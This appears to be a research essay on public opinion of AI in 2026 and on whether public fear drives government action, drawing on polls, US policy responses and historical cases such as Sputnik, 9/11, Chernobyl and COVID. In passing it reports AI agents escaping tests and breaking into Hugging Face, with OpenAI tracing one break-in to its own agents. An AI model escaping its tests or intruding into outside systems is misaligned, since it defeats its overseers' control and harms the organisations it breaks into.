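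The figures on the pace of development come from Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* and Bull's (2026) *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Different organizations conducted the two surveys, so the two-point fall is not evidence of a real change, but a large rise in alarm would probably still have shown up in the figures.

The only measure of AI's general effect that rose is the Reuters/Ipsos series on society. The 39 percent result was the highest since the series began in March, but the rise from August could easily be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

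√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points

which is larger than the 3-point rise. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 36 to 39 percent, a pollster would need about 4,100 people in each survey, and the September poll had 1,277.

The rise in opposition to local data centres is more than twice as large. In March, people's main reasons for opposing them were electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). These reasons are unrelated to agents escaping from tests.

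#### The souring that came first

American opinion of AI had already worsened before July. Birnbaum reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent, according to trend tables from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

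Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025. The results appeared on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents, but they don't reflect a reaction to that finding because the interviews took place in May.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll from June shows that worry grew more slowly over a longer period. It found that 73 percent of respondents were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68 percent in 2023 (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*).

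Hostility to AI rose clearly between 2025 and late 2026, but most of the rise on these questions happened before the agents reached Hugging Face. Comparing polls from only those two dates could therefore overstate the incidents' effect.

### Incidents or warnings

YouGov's reports from September give a stronger impression of change. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey of 18–21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings about AI. Editors publish articles about AI when it is in the news, so an article's date is a poor guide to when opinion began to change. The timing of these reports is therefore only weak evidence that the warnings mattered.

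The September Reuters/Ipsos poll is better evidence that the warnings reached more people than the incidents did. In that poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, a larger audience than Engagious found for the break-in a few weeks earlier. The comparison is rough, because people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and the reports of 26 August may have made the break-in better known by September.

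Even perfect data on awareness would not fully separate the effects of the incidents from those of the warnings, because the incidents probably helped produce the warnings. Amodei might not have called for a slowdown without the summer's break-ins. In that case, the incidents could have influenced millions of people who never heard of them, by alarming insiders whose warnings the public did hear. Kasperson and colleagues' framework allows for this, with the insiders as a station between the event and the public.

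The events also happened too close together to separate their effects. Between the August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls, three organizations published reports on the break-in, Anthropic disclosed another incident, Coxon resigned, and the executives called for a slowdown. A three-point rise could be a response to any of these events or to none of them.

A pollster could have learned more by interviewing a new sample every week from June onward, or by interviewing the same people before and after the events and asking which ones they had heard about. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that put the same core questions to 1,330 adults in February and March and to 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The second survey ended the day before OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, so a later round could use it as an almost clean baseline.

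### The split between left and right

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and June 2026, even though the two parties moved in opposite directions. The share fell from 59 to 49 percent among Republicans and rose from 46 to 56 percent among Democrats. The changes were largest among liberal Democrats, whose share rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose share fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

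Fear of extinction also rose among liberals, but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If liberals are about a quarter of the population, their 19-point rise adds only about 5 points to the national figure. That could be mistaken for a small general increase, though nearly all of it came from liberals.

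YouGov compared two points in time, three years apart, so its figures cannot show how much of the rise came after July 2026. Pew interviewed people in June, before the incidents, and found that the parties had already switched positions. The incidents therefore did not start the split, though they may have widened it.

#### Cultural cognition

Cultural cognition is the tendency to judge dangers in ways that fit one's values. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues developed the idea from Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's work on how societies choose what to fear. People who value individual enterprise tend to doubt warnings that industry is dangerous, because the danger would justify restricting it. People who value equality believe these warnings more readily, because they already suspect that industry enriches a few at others' expense.

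On this theory, liberals should become more afraid of AI as they come to associate it with billionaires, layoffs and power-hungry data centres, and conservatives less afraid as they come to associate it with business and national strength. This fits what happened after 2023. But the theory doesn't explain why Republicans were more worried until then, since neither side's basic values changed in three years. It can explain the reversal only if AI came to stand for something different.

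The change may have happened simply because people take their opinions from politicians they trust. Trump promoted AI, and the most conservative Republicans became less concerned about it. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and the most liberal Democrats became more concerned. To find out which explanation is right, a pollster would have to measure values separately from party. If people follow politicians, Republican voters could become alarmed soon after Republican leaders do, whereas a change in values would take much longer.

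Cultural cognition also predicts that learning about AI will divide people further. In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan and colleagues gave some Americans balanced information about nanotechnology, which few of them knew about. Those who read it split along cultural lines over the technology's risks and benefits, while people who received no information differed little by values. If people respond to AI the same way, wider coverage of an incident would harden views on both sides, though Engagious reported no such split when it told its focus groups about Hugging Face.

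#### How deep the split goes

The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Depending on the poll, the table's left column covers liberals, Democrats or people who voted Democratic for president in 2024, and the right column covers their counterparts. The Politico results come from the poll that Rowland describes.

| Poll (2026) | Answer | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
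| Pew, June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Politico, September | Risk of destroying humanity is significant or almost certain | 43% | 34% | 9 |
| ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| YouGov, September | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Support stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |
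| YouGov, September | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Gaps this large would make it harder to pass a law that needs votes from both parties. But 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation, against their own president's position. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, majorities in every partisan group also saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Hacking, the danger demonstrated by the 2026 incidents, was therefore less divisive than the extinction that insiders warned about.

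### What the United States government did by December

Most of the public said they supported regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of registered voters thought the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54 percent said the same about Congress.

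The main official measures were as follows:

| Measure | Under way before the July break-in? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | Six companies signed on 29 September; voluntary |
| "Super Intelligence Force" | No | Trump named its head on 4 October |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Apparently | An official confirmed it on 30 September |
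| California's SB 53 | Yes, signed in 2025 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House framework for AI legislation | Yes, March | Congress had not enacted it |
| House bill on the most advanced models | Yes, June | Not law |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | No | Formed in November |

#### The accord, the task force and the inquiry

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with Trump, agreeing to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems. As Reuters points out, the accord states no consequences for a company that fails to comply. It came 17 days after Amodei's essay, so the executives' warnings probably did more to bring it about than the break-in did. Trump was still urging the industry to police itself, so the accord does not look like the act of a frightened president.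 It may have reduced the pressure for a law by letting him show that he had done something.

A White House official told Reuters that the task force's job was to ensure that "America continues to lead the world" in AI. If so, the government responded to public worry about AI partly by promising more AI, and the task force may not count as mobilization even though it is a new institution. The administration had also renamed the former AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, for the second time. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and lawmakers are likely to ask how changes in its staff and leadership have affected its capacity.

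Axios reported in September that the FTC's inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The inquiry looks like part of the same response as the accord because it became public a day later.

#### The states

California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models before the summer's break-ins. New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act by April 2026, and developers had to start registering in November. Regulators may enforce both laws more strictly because of the break-ins. State laws may push Congress to act, since companies dislike following several sets of rules. Nat Purser, who works on American policy for a group that wants mandatory audits, said state laws and greater public engagement had made her more hopeful about federal regulation than she was a year earlier.

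#### Congress

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to postpone the coming recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut". By the end of the month, the senators still working on a bill had stalled too, and Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they could even introduce one before the election.

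Timing was part of the problem, because the warnings came days before members of Congress left to campaign. But when they returned, they still disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws, and about who should write it. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a new committee on AI, telling reporters that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Ted Cruz, who chaired one of the committees that would lose influence, said the plan made no sense. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These disputes are about power within Congress, and a more frightened public would not necessarily settle them.

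By early December, Congress had passed no law setting safety rules for the most advanced AI systems, but it was moving faster on other AI matters. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, after a scandal about sales to China by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Electricity bills and Chinese espionage were familiar worries, and people had already organized around them, as they had not yet done around rogue agents.

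#### After the elections

The midterms gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, but WilmerHale lists their themes as job losses, utility bills linked to data centres, and children's safety. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

Legislators also responded to the incidents. The new bipartisan House caucus planned to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction and to advise Congress on the causes. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents. A new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt the development of more advanced AI, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expected support for unrestricted development to "break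 dramatically" once it started to weaken, the kind of shift an availability entrepreneur would hope for.

Five months is a short time to judge the response. California's governor signed the state's companion chatbot law a year after the first lawsuit, so a federal law passed in the summer of 2027 would have taken no longer. By then, though, it would be hard to tell how much the Hugging Face incident had contributed to the law and how much the election had.

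## Whether public fear drove past government mobilizations

Governments have acted quickly after several frightening events. Public fear may have pushed them to act, but officials may also have wanted to act already and found that a frightened public would let them, or they may have spread the alarm themselves to win support. Surveys, the order of events and the earlier history of the laws help to tell these possibilities apart. In most of the well-known cases, advocates had a plan before the event, and public fear did more to weaken their opponents than to shape the plan.

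### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists partly attribute sudden policy changes to focusing events. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines these as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, with the harm concentrated in a particular place or group, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. By this definition, an explosion at a chemical plant is a focusing event but a slow rise in asthma is not, even if it kills more people.

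Birkland compared how Congress dealt with several kinds of disaster. Congress discussed prevention more after earthquakes than after hurricanes, because seismologists and engineers had organized to address the danger and had proposals to offer. No such group existed for hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief for victims. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped end a deadlock of about 14 years over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

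John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why a proposal can wait so long. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy and concluded that three things usually develop separately: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists are working on, and the political situation, including the public mood and election results. When all three favour the same change, a "policy window" opens for a short time. Someone who has promoted a proposal for years can then present it as the answer to the new problem.

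These theories explain laws better than they predict them, because anyone can say after a proposal fails that the policy window was closed. But they have two implications that historians can check. Laws passed after a disaster should mostly resemble proposals that existed before it, and equally frightening events should have different results depending on who was prepared.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. In the familiar account, Americans panicked because they realized that a rocket able to lift a satellite could also carry a nuclear bomb to their cities. Ryan and Keeley repeat this account in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, but add that President Dwight Eisenhower's administration knew a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of the year.

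#### What the surveys found

Surveys from the time show much less alarm. The social psychologist Donald Michael collected them and published his analysis in 1960. He had already presented the main results at a meeting in October 1958, summarized in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958):

| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Gallup, Washington and Chicago | 50% thought Sputnik was a blow to American prestige |
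| Gallup | 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance |
| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune*, Minnesota | 65% thought the country could launch its own satellite within 30 days |
| Opinion Research Corporation | 13% thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, 46% that it was at least level |

Michael concluded that any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public". The surveys he cites are good evidence against a national panic but weaker evidence against quiet worry, because they asked mostly about the country's standing, and people can think their country will catch up and still be uneasy. Samuel Lubell, who interviewed people in New Jersey, thought he sensed misgivings beneath their apparent unconcern.

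News of the satellite reached almost everyone. In *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight* (Dick, 2015), the sociologist William Bainbridge reviews two surveys, taken six months before and six months after the launch. The share of Americans who had heard nothing about satellites fell from 54 to 8 percent. The share who mentioned competition between the United States and Russia rose from 1 to 20 percent, still a minority. Some people were thrilled. In PBS's *Sputnik Declassified*, the writer Paul Dickson recalls watching the satellite cross the sky as a student and feeling "electrified, delirious".

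Opinion abroad gave the government a separate reason to act. Bainbridge reproduces figures from a 1960 article by the political scientist Gabriel Almond on which country people thought was ahead in science:

| Country surveyed | November 1957: US ahead | November 1957: Russia ahead | October 1958: US ahead | October 1958: Russia ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 20% | 58% | 43% | 30% |
| France | 11% | 49% | 20% | 34% |
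| Italy | 23% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| West Germany | 36% | 32% | 44% | 23% |

American officials were competing with the Soviet Union for these allies' confidence, so they had reason to worry even if voters at home were calm.

Officials also seem to have overestimated the alarm at home. Less than two weeks after the launch of Sputnik, the United States Information Agency, which monitored opinion abroad, informally analyzed reactions to it. According to NASA's summary, the agency thought that near-hysteria in the United States was making friendly countries more worried. Michael suggested that leaders had judged the public's interest by the amount of news coverage. The day after the launch, the *New York Times* ran a three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* put a short article on page three. Policymakers presumably read the *Times*, but Michael thought the *Sentinel*'s coverage was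 closer to most Americans' view.

#### Who pressed for action

The public argument took several days to build. According to NASA's history of those weeks, some Americans went outside one October evening to look for the satellite, while others stayed in to watch the first episode of *Leave It to Beaver*. On 9 October, Eisenhower told reporters that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air". He did not mention that, in his view, a satellite crossing other countries without protest set a useful precedent for American spy satellites. Senator Richard Russell, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon", and the editor of *Aviation Week* attacked the administration in a series of editorials.

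Time magazine pointed out that the Congress accusing Eisenhower of neglecting defence had itself cut his defence budget by about $2 billion. The public was less inclined to blame him than his opponents were. When Gallup asked in late November who was at fault for letting the Russians get ahead, about 5 percent named the president.

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, did the most to turn Sputnik into a political issue. His adviser George Reedy recalled in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998) that a fellow Democrat, Charles Brewton, persuaded him that space could "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. Reedy sent Johnson a long memorandum on 17 October, when Sputnik had been in orbit for 13 days. He remembered writing that the immediate public reaction would probably be fear, which means he was still predicting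 a fear that had supposedly already gripped the country.

Johnson began hearings on 25 November. According to NASA's *60 years ago*, they lasted six weeks and included 73 expert witnesses. Time's *Unpleasant Information* quotes his opening statement, in which he said the Soviet satellites had challenged American supremacy "and even our equality". Reedy thought this was one of only three or four times in the century that Congress, not the president, took the initiative on a major law. Reedy had worked for Johnson and may have overstated Johnson's role, but Eisenhower's reluctance supports his account.

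#### ARPA, NASA and the education act

The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958. Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, wanted a single office to manage space and missile-defence projects because the army, navy and air force were competing over them. ARPA was an administrative response to this rivalry, which Sputnik had made embarrassing, and few voters are likely to have had an opinion on it.

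On 29 July 1958, Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA. NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an existing federal aircraft research agency, which is one reason it could start work that October. Johnson and his allies had pressed for a civilian space programme, while Reedy recalled that the president and the Pentagon were thinking almost entirely about weapons.

The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 is the clearest example of advocates using the moment. For years, the Senate had passed bills for federal school funding, and the House had blocked them. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, recalled in 1983 that opponents could rely on three issues, which he called "Reds, race, and religion". Opponents warned of federal control over what children learned, southern members feared that the money would come with conditions on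 segregation, and Catholics wanted a share for their own schools.

Soon after the launch, McClure wrote to the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, that Sputnik was their opportunity. He and his colleagues spent several weeks asking scientific societies and language teachers what they needed, and had a bill by January. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, testified for the bill, which made it hard to call socialist. McClure also thought of putting "defense" in the title. He considered the name "God-awful", but asked, "How could you attack it?" Representative Carl Elliott reacted to the launch in much the same way, saying, "This is our chance to do something," one of his staff told WHYY in *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*.

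McClure remembered the public as "all upset" and "fretting in the streets", which is hard to reconcile with the surveys. He may have misremembered after 25 years, or he may have assumed that the rest of the country felt the way Washington did. But the bill's supporters and opponents both seem to have believed that the public was alarmed, and that belief could have influenced votes even if it was wrong.

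#### After the first year

The urgency soon faded. According to Time, Representative George Mahon complained during the 1958 defence budget debate that Americans had been "aroused, humiliated, angry, frustrated and determined" the previous October, but that their anger had since cooled. The education act still became law later, when its supporters had a finished bill and a coalition behind it.

The public did not demand the much larger programme that followed, either. In May 1961, as President John F. Kennedy was proposing to send astronauts to the Moon, Gallup found that 58 percent of Americans did not want to spend an estimated $40 billion on it and 33 percent did. Naming the price probably lowered support, since in another survey eight months later, 52 percent saw at least some need to land an American on the Moon. But none of the polls Bainbridge reviews found a majority for an all-out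 race.

Belief in a Soviet lead in missiles grew after the first shock. The share of Americans who thought Russia was ahead rose from 40 percent in October 1958 to 47 percent in February 1960, while Democrats were campaigning on a supposed missile gap. It fell to 30 percent by February 1961, after Kennedy won the election. The United States was probably ahead in most kinds of military rocket throughout, so politicians appear to have created some of this concern.

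### 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 frightened Americans without anyone having to persuade them of the danger. Hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning, and much of the attack was shown on live television. In April 2000, about 24 percent of Americans told Gallup they were worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism. On the day of the attacks, 58 percent did.

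It stayed near that level in early October, when the first illness from mailed anthrax spores became public, and fell to about 35 percent by late November. Expectations of another attack lasted somewhat longer. In October, about 85 percent told Gallup that one was likely within weeks, and about half still thought so in March 2002. The most acute fear lasted around three months, but worry stayed above its earlier level for years.

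#### Deaths on the road

Fear changed people's behavior as well as their poll answers. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer (2004) argued that many Americans avoided flying after the attacks and drove instead, which is more dangerous. He compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years. Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* reports the result as 353 additional deaths, more than the 266 people who died on the four hijacked aircraft. Gigerenzer later estimated about 1,500 additional deaths over a full year.

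These estimates depend heavily on the baseline, the number of road deaths expected without the attacks. Roughly 10,500 people died on American roads in an average three months, so 353 extra deaths is a rise of only about 3 percent, and a small change in the baseline changes the estimate a great deal. Researchers who projected from the trend between 2000 and 2001, instead of using a five-year average, estimated 1,018 extra deaths. They also found most of the increase on local roads, which few people would use as a substitute for a flight.

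Kuss and colleagues, in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, raised the more basic objection that national figures can show that flying fell and road deaths rose, but not that the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown. The mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals is called the ecological fallacy. Fear of flying probably caused some deaths, but nobody knows how many.

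Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer later investigated why the effect varied between states, and why Spaniards did not turn to driving in the same way after terrorists bombed trains in Madrid in 2004. In the American data, driving increased most where people had more cars and better roads, and closeness to New York mattered less. So even in private life, the way people acted on their fear depended partly on the alternatives they had.

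#### Fear compared with anger

The attacks also made people angry, and anger can lead to different political demands than fear does. Jennifer Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff separated the two emotions in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003).

About two months after the attacks, 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 took part in the study from home. Some wrote about what frightened them most about the attacks, then saw and heard news items chosen to arouse fear. Others did the same for anger. All then estimated the chances of various dangers and gave opinions on several policies.

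People in the fear group gave higher estimates of risk and planned more precautions than people in the anger group. Those made angry were more in favour of deporting foreigners without valid visas and less in favour of building closer ties with Muslim countries. The emotions people reported soon after the attacks predicted their later risk estimates in a similar way.

On average, participants estimated that they had a 20.5 percent chance of being hurt by terrorism in the next year. If they had been right, terrorists would have hurt more than 50 million Americans that year. Anger made people more optimistic about such dangers, but their estimates were still inaccurate.

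The experiment measured policy preferences with single questions, so it is stronger evidence about perceived risk than about those preferences. It still shows a problem with treating all public alarm as fear, because an angry public may support punishing an enemy while believing that the danger is fairly small. A government that responds to anger could neglect precautions.

#### The Patriot Act and the Department of Homeland Security

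The Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, became law on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Senate passed it 98 to 1. The Justice Department wrote the first draft within about a week, partly because officials already had a list of powers they wanted. The Clinton administration had asked Congress for some similar powers in the 1990s, including broader authority for wiretaps that follow a suspect from one telephone to another, and Congress had refused part of the request.

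Public opinion did move in the government's favour. In 1997, the Pew Research Center found that 29 percent of Americans thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Just after the September 11 attacks, the figure was 55 percent. Probably few people were asking for specific changes to surveillance law, but a senator who opposed the Patriot Act would have had to explain that vote if another attack followed. Congress set several of the act's powers to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006, when public fear was well below its peak.

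The Department of Homeland Security took longer to create. A federal commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had recommended a similar agency early in 2001, and Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill to create one that March, but it did not pass. After the attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman and others revived the idea, but President George W. Bush preferred a small office in the White House.

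Bush dropped his opposition to a Department of Homeland Security in June 2002, while Congress was investigating why the intelligence agencies had missed signs of the plot. He signed the Homeland Security Act that November, more than 14 months after the attacks, creating a department that combined 22 existing agencies. Public fear, as measured in polls, had dropped long before then. Embarrassment over intelligence failures, pressure from Congress and the approaching midterm elections explain the timing better than public fear does.

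### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Sputnik and 11 September led the United States to build new institutions and acquire new powers. Accidents at nuclear plants led governments to restrict a technology, which is closer to what many people worried about AI hope for.

The reactor at Three Mile Island began to melt down on 28 March 1979, and roughly 140,000 people left the area. A film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, *The China Syndrome*, had opened 12 days earlier. In polls by CBS News and the *New York Times*, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent just after the accident. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate. Regulators then demanded better operator training and emergency plans, and the industry set up an institute to inspect its plants.

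After the Three Mile Island accident, the government approved no new reactors until 2012, though fear was only part of the reason. Utilities had already cancelled dozens of planned reactors before the accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were rising. A campaign against nuclear power was also already under way. Three Mile Island is still a good example of an accident with high signal value.

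Chernobyl was far worse. The explosion on 26 April 1986 sent radioactive material across much of Europe, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. American support for new nuclear plants fell to 34 percent. On 26 September, governments adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires countries to notify others of an accident whose effects may cross borders, and the other sets out how they can ask for help.

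Governments could act this quickly because much of the work was already done. After Three Mile Island, the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and giving assistance, and its lawyers could turn these into treaties. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to create a forum that both sides of the Cold War would accept. Governments were also angry that Moscow had withheld information from them, and a duty to report accidents placed little burden on them.

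The treaties left each country to decide whether to limit nuclear power, and similar fears led to different results. Italian voters backed three measures against nuclear power by large majorities in a November 1987 referendum, and Italy had shut its last plants by 1990. France, which depended on reactors for most of its electricity, kept building them. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan has the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan afterward. Germany, however, decided to close its reactors.

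### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, so it should have produced the largest commitment of all if mobilization depended mainly on the number of deaths. In April 2020, 45 percent of respondents to Gallup's open question named the virus the country's most important problem, about the same share as named terrorism in October 2001.

The government did respond to the immediate emergency. It spent about $4.6 trillion on relief, and its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, helped companies deliver the first authorized doses within a year. In September 2021, the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, about 1.4 percent of the cost of relief, but Congress did not fund the plan.

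In December 2022, Congress passed a more modest law that created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but the second Trump administration left the office with almost no staff. Member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, but left one of the hardest questions, how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. The United States had withdrawn from the negotiations.

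Several explanations are plausible, and they could all be true. The deaths came over years instead of on one day, so the whole country never learned of the harm at a single moment. People also grew used to the virus, and by the summer of 2022 only a few percent still called it the most important problem.

Politics probably mattered more. Many Americans came to see closed schools, masks and vaccine requirements as the harm they wanted protection from. By autumn 2021, legislatures in at least half the states had passed laws limiting health officials' emergency powers. The parties disagreed even about how dangerous the virus was. In July 2020, Pew found that 85 percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans thought it was a major threat to the health of the population. After 11 September, by contrast, leaders of both parties agreed on who the enemy was, and most people could support new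 security measures without giving up much in daily life.

Public health experts had warned of a pandemic for years and had detailed plans, but that was not enough either. Preparedness has few natural supporters, because its benefits are invisible if it works, and the people it will save do not know who they are. A stockpile of masks has fewer supporters in Congress than the education act, which offered money to schools and universities in every state, or Homeland Security, which gave local police and fire departments new grants.

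### Whether fear caused, permitted or followed government action

The table lists the main measures alongside what existed before each event. Times run from the event, or from March 2020 for COVID-19.

| Measure | What already existed | Time to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act | Requests for similar powers in the 1990s | 6 weeks |
| Nuclear accident treaties | IAEA guidelines | 5 months |
| NASA | A federal agency for research on aircraft | 10 months |
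| National Defense Education Act | Years of failed school-aid bills | 11 months |
| Department of Homeland Security | A commission's proposal and a House bill | 14 months |
| Pandemic preparedness law of 2022 | Earlier preparedness laws | 33 months |

The case that fear drove governments to act is strongest where ordinary people made the decision themselves. Italians voted directly on nuclear power, and the Chernobyl disaster is the obvious reason they voted against it. Fear also explains why Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks, after similar proposals had failed in calmer years. It doesn't explain why the act contained those particular powers, or why Congress created the Department of Homeland Security a year later, when the worst of the fear had passed.

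The view that public fear permitted these mobilizations fits more of the evidence than the view that it drove them. McClure and his colleagues wanted federal money for schools before Sputnik, and the Justice Department wanted more surveillance before the September 11 attacks. Each event made it harder for opponents to refuse. Public fear still mattered, because without the event those plans might have waited another decade. But the same fear could have supported a different law if other people had been ready with one.

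Sputnik gives some support to the view that elites produced the fear, since newspapers and politicians were alarmed before most of the public was, and several of them had something to gain. *Public opinion and external threats*, a 1994 article on Eisenhower's response, says that studies that find policy following opinion could be misleading if leaders manipulated the opinion first. The view that elites produced the fear does not fit 11 September and Chernobyl well, because the danger was plain before any politician described it. Even in the Sputnik case, Johnson could not have won so much attention for his hearings if the Soviet Union had not put a satellite in orbit.

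Politicians can also act on public fear that hardly exists. In 1957, members of Congress had few polls and many newspapers from which to judge the public mood, and they appear to have overestimated how frightened people were and legislated accordingly. Their mistake may have affected policy much as a real panic would have. Alarm among insiders can also directly prompt a government to act, as it seems to have done before the White House accord on AI in September 2026.

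People remember Sputnik and 11 September largely because governments acted after them. There is no comparable list of frightening events after which governments did little, though COVID-19 suggests that such a list might be long. Sputnik and 11 September can therefore show how fear contributes to mobilization, but not how often it does.

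## Which AI events would meet the conditions for public fear

Research on dread, imagery and victims can only suggest which AI disasters would frighten people, and why, because those disasters have not happened. Historians who argue over how frightened people were after Sputnik, by contrast, have polls to draw on. A checklist based on the research shows that the deadliest event considered here has the weakest link to AI, and that the event with perhaps the clearest link hurts nobody.

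### Eight conditions

| Condition | What to ask about an event | Support from research |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | Does the harm seem deadly, catastrophic and beyond people's control? | Strong for average ratings of hazards |
| Unfamiliarity | Is the danger new or poorly understood? | Weak on its own, but it may matter after an accident |
| Signal value | Do people take the event as a sign of worse to come? | Mostly case studies |
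| Ready images | Can people easily recall or picture it? | Good for judgements of frequency, modest for persuasion |
| Identifiable victims | Can particular people tell the story or stand for it? | Near zero in donation experiments, stronger in the chatbot cases |
| Personal relevance | Can people picture it happening to them soon? | Moderate, from message tests |
| Clear link to AI | Do people soon learn, from a source they believe, that AI was a cause? | Logic more than experiments |
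| Available remedy | Can government offer something that seems likely to help? | Moderate, from health warnings and past laws |

The last two conditions, a link to AI and a remedy, work differently from the others. A disaster can terrify people who never connect it with AI, but they will be afraid of something else, such as viruses or terrorists. A remedy probably has little effect on how frightened people are at first, but it affects whether they demand action or try not to think about the danger. Adding up an event's ratings would be misleading, because high ratings on other conditions can't make up for a missing link to AI.

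### Seven events

The ratings depend on the details, so each event needs a short description:

- Pandemic: a small group uses AI to help make a virus, which kills millions.
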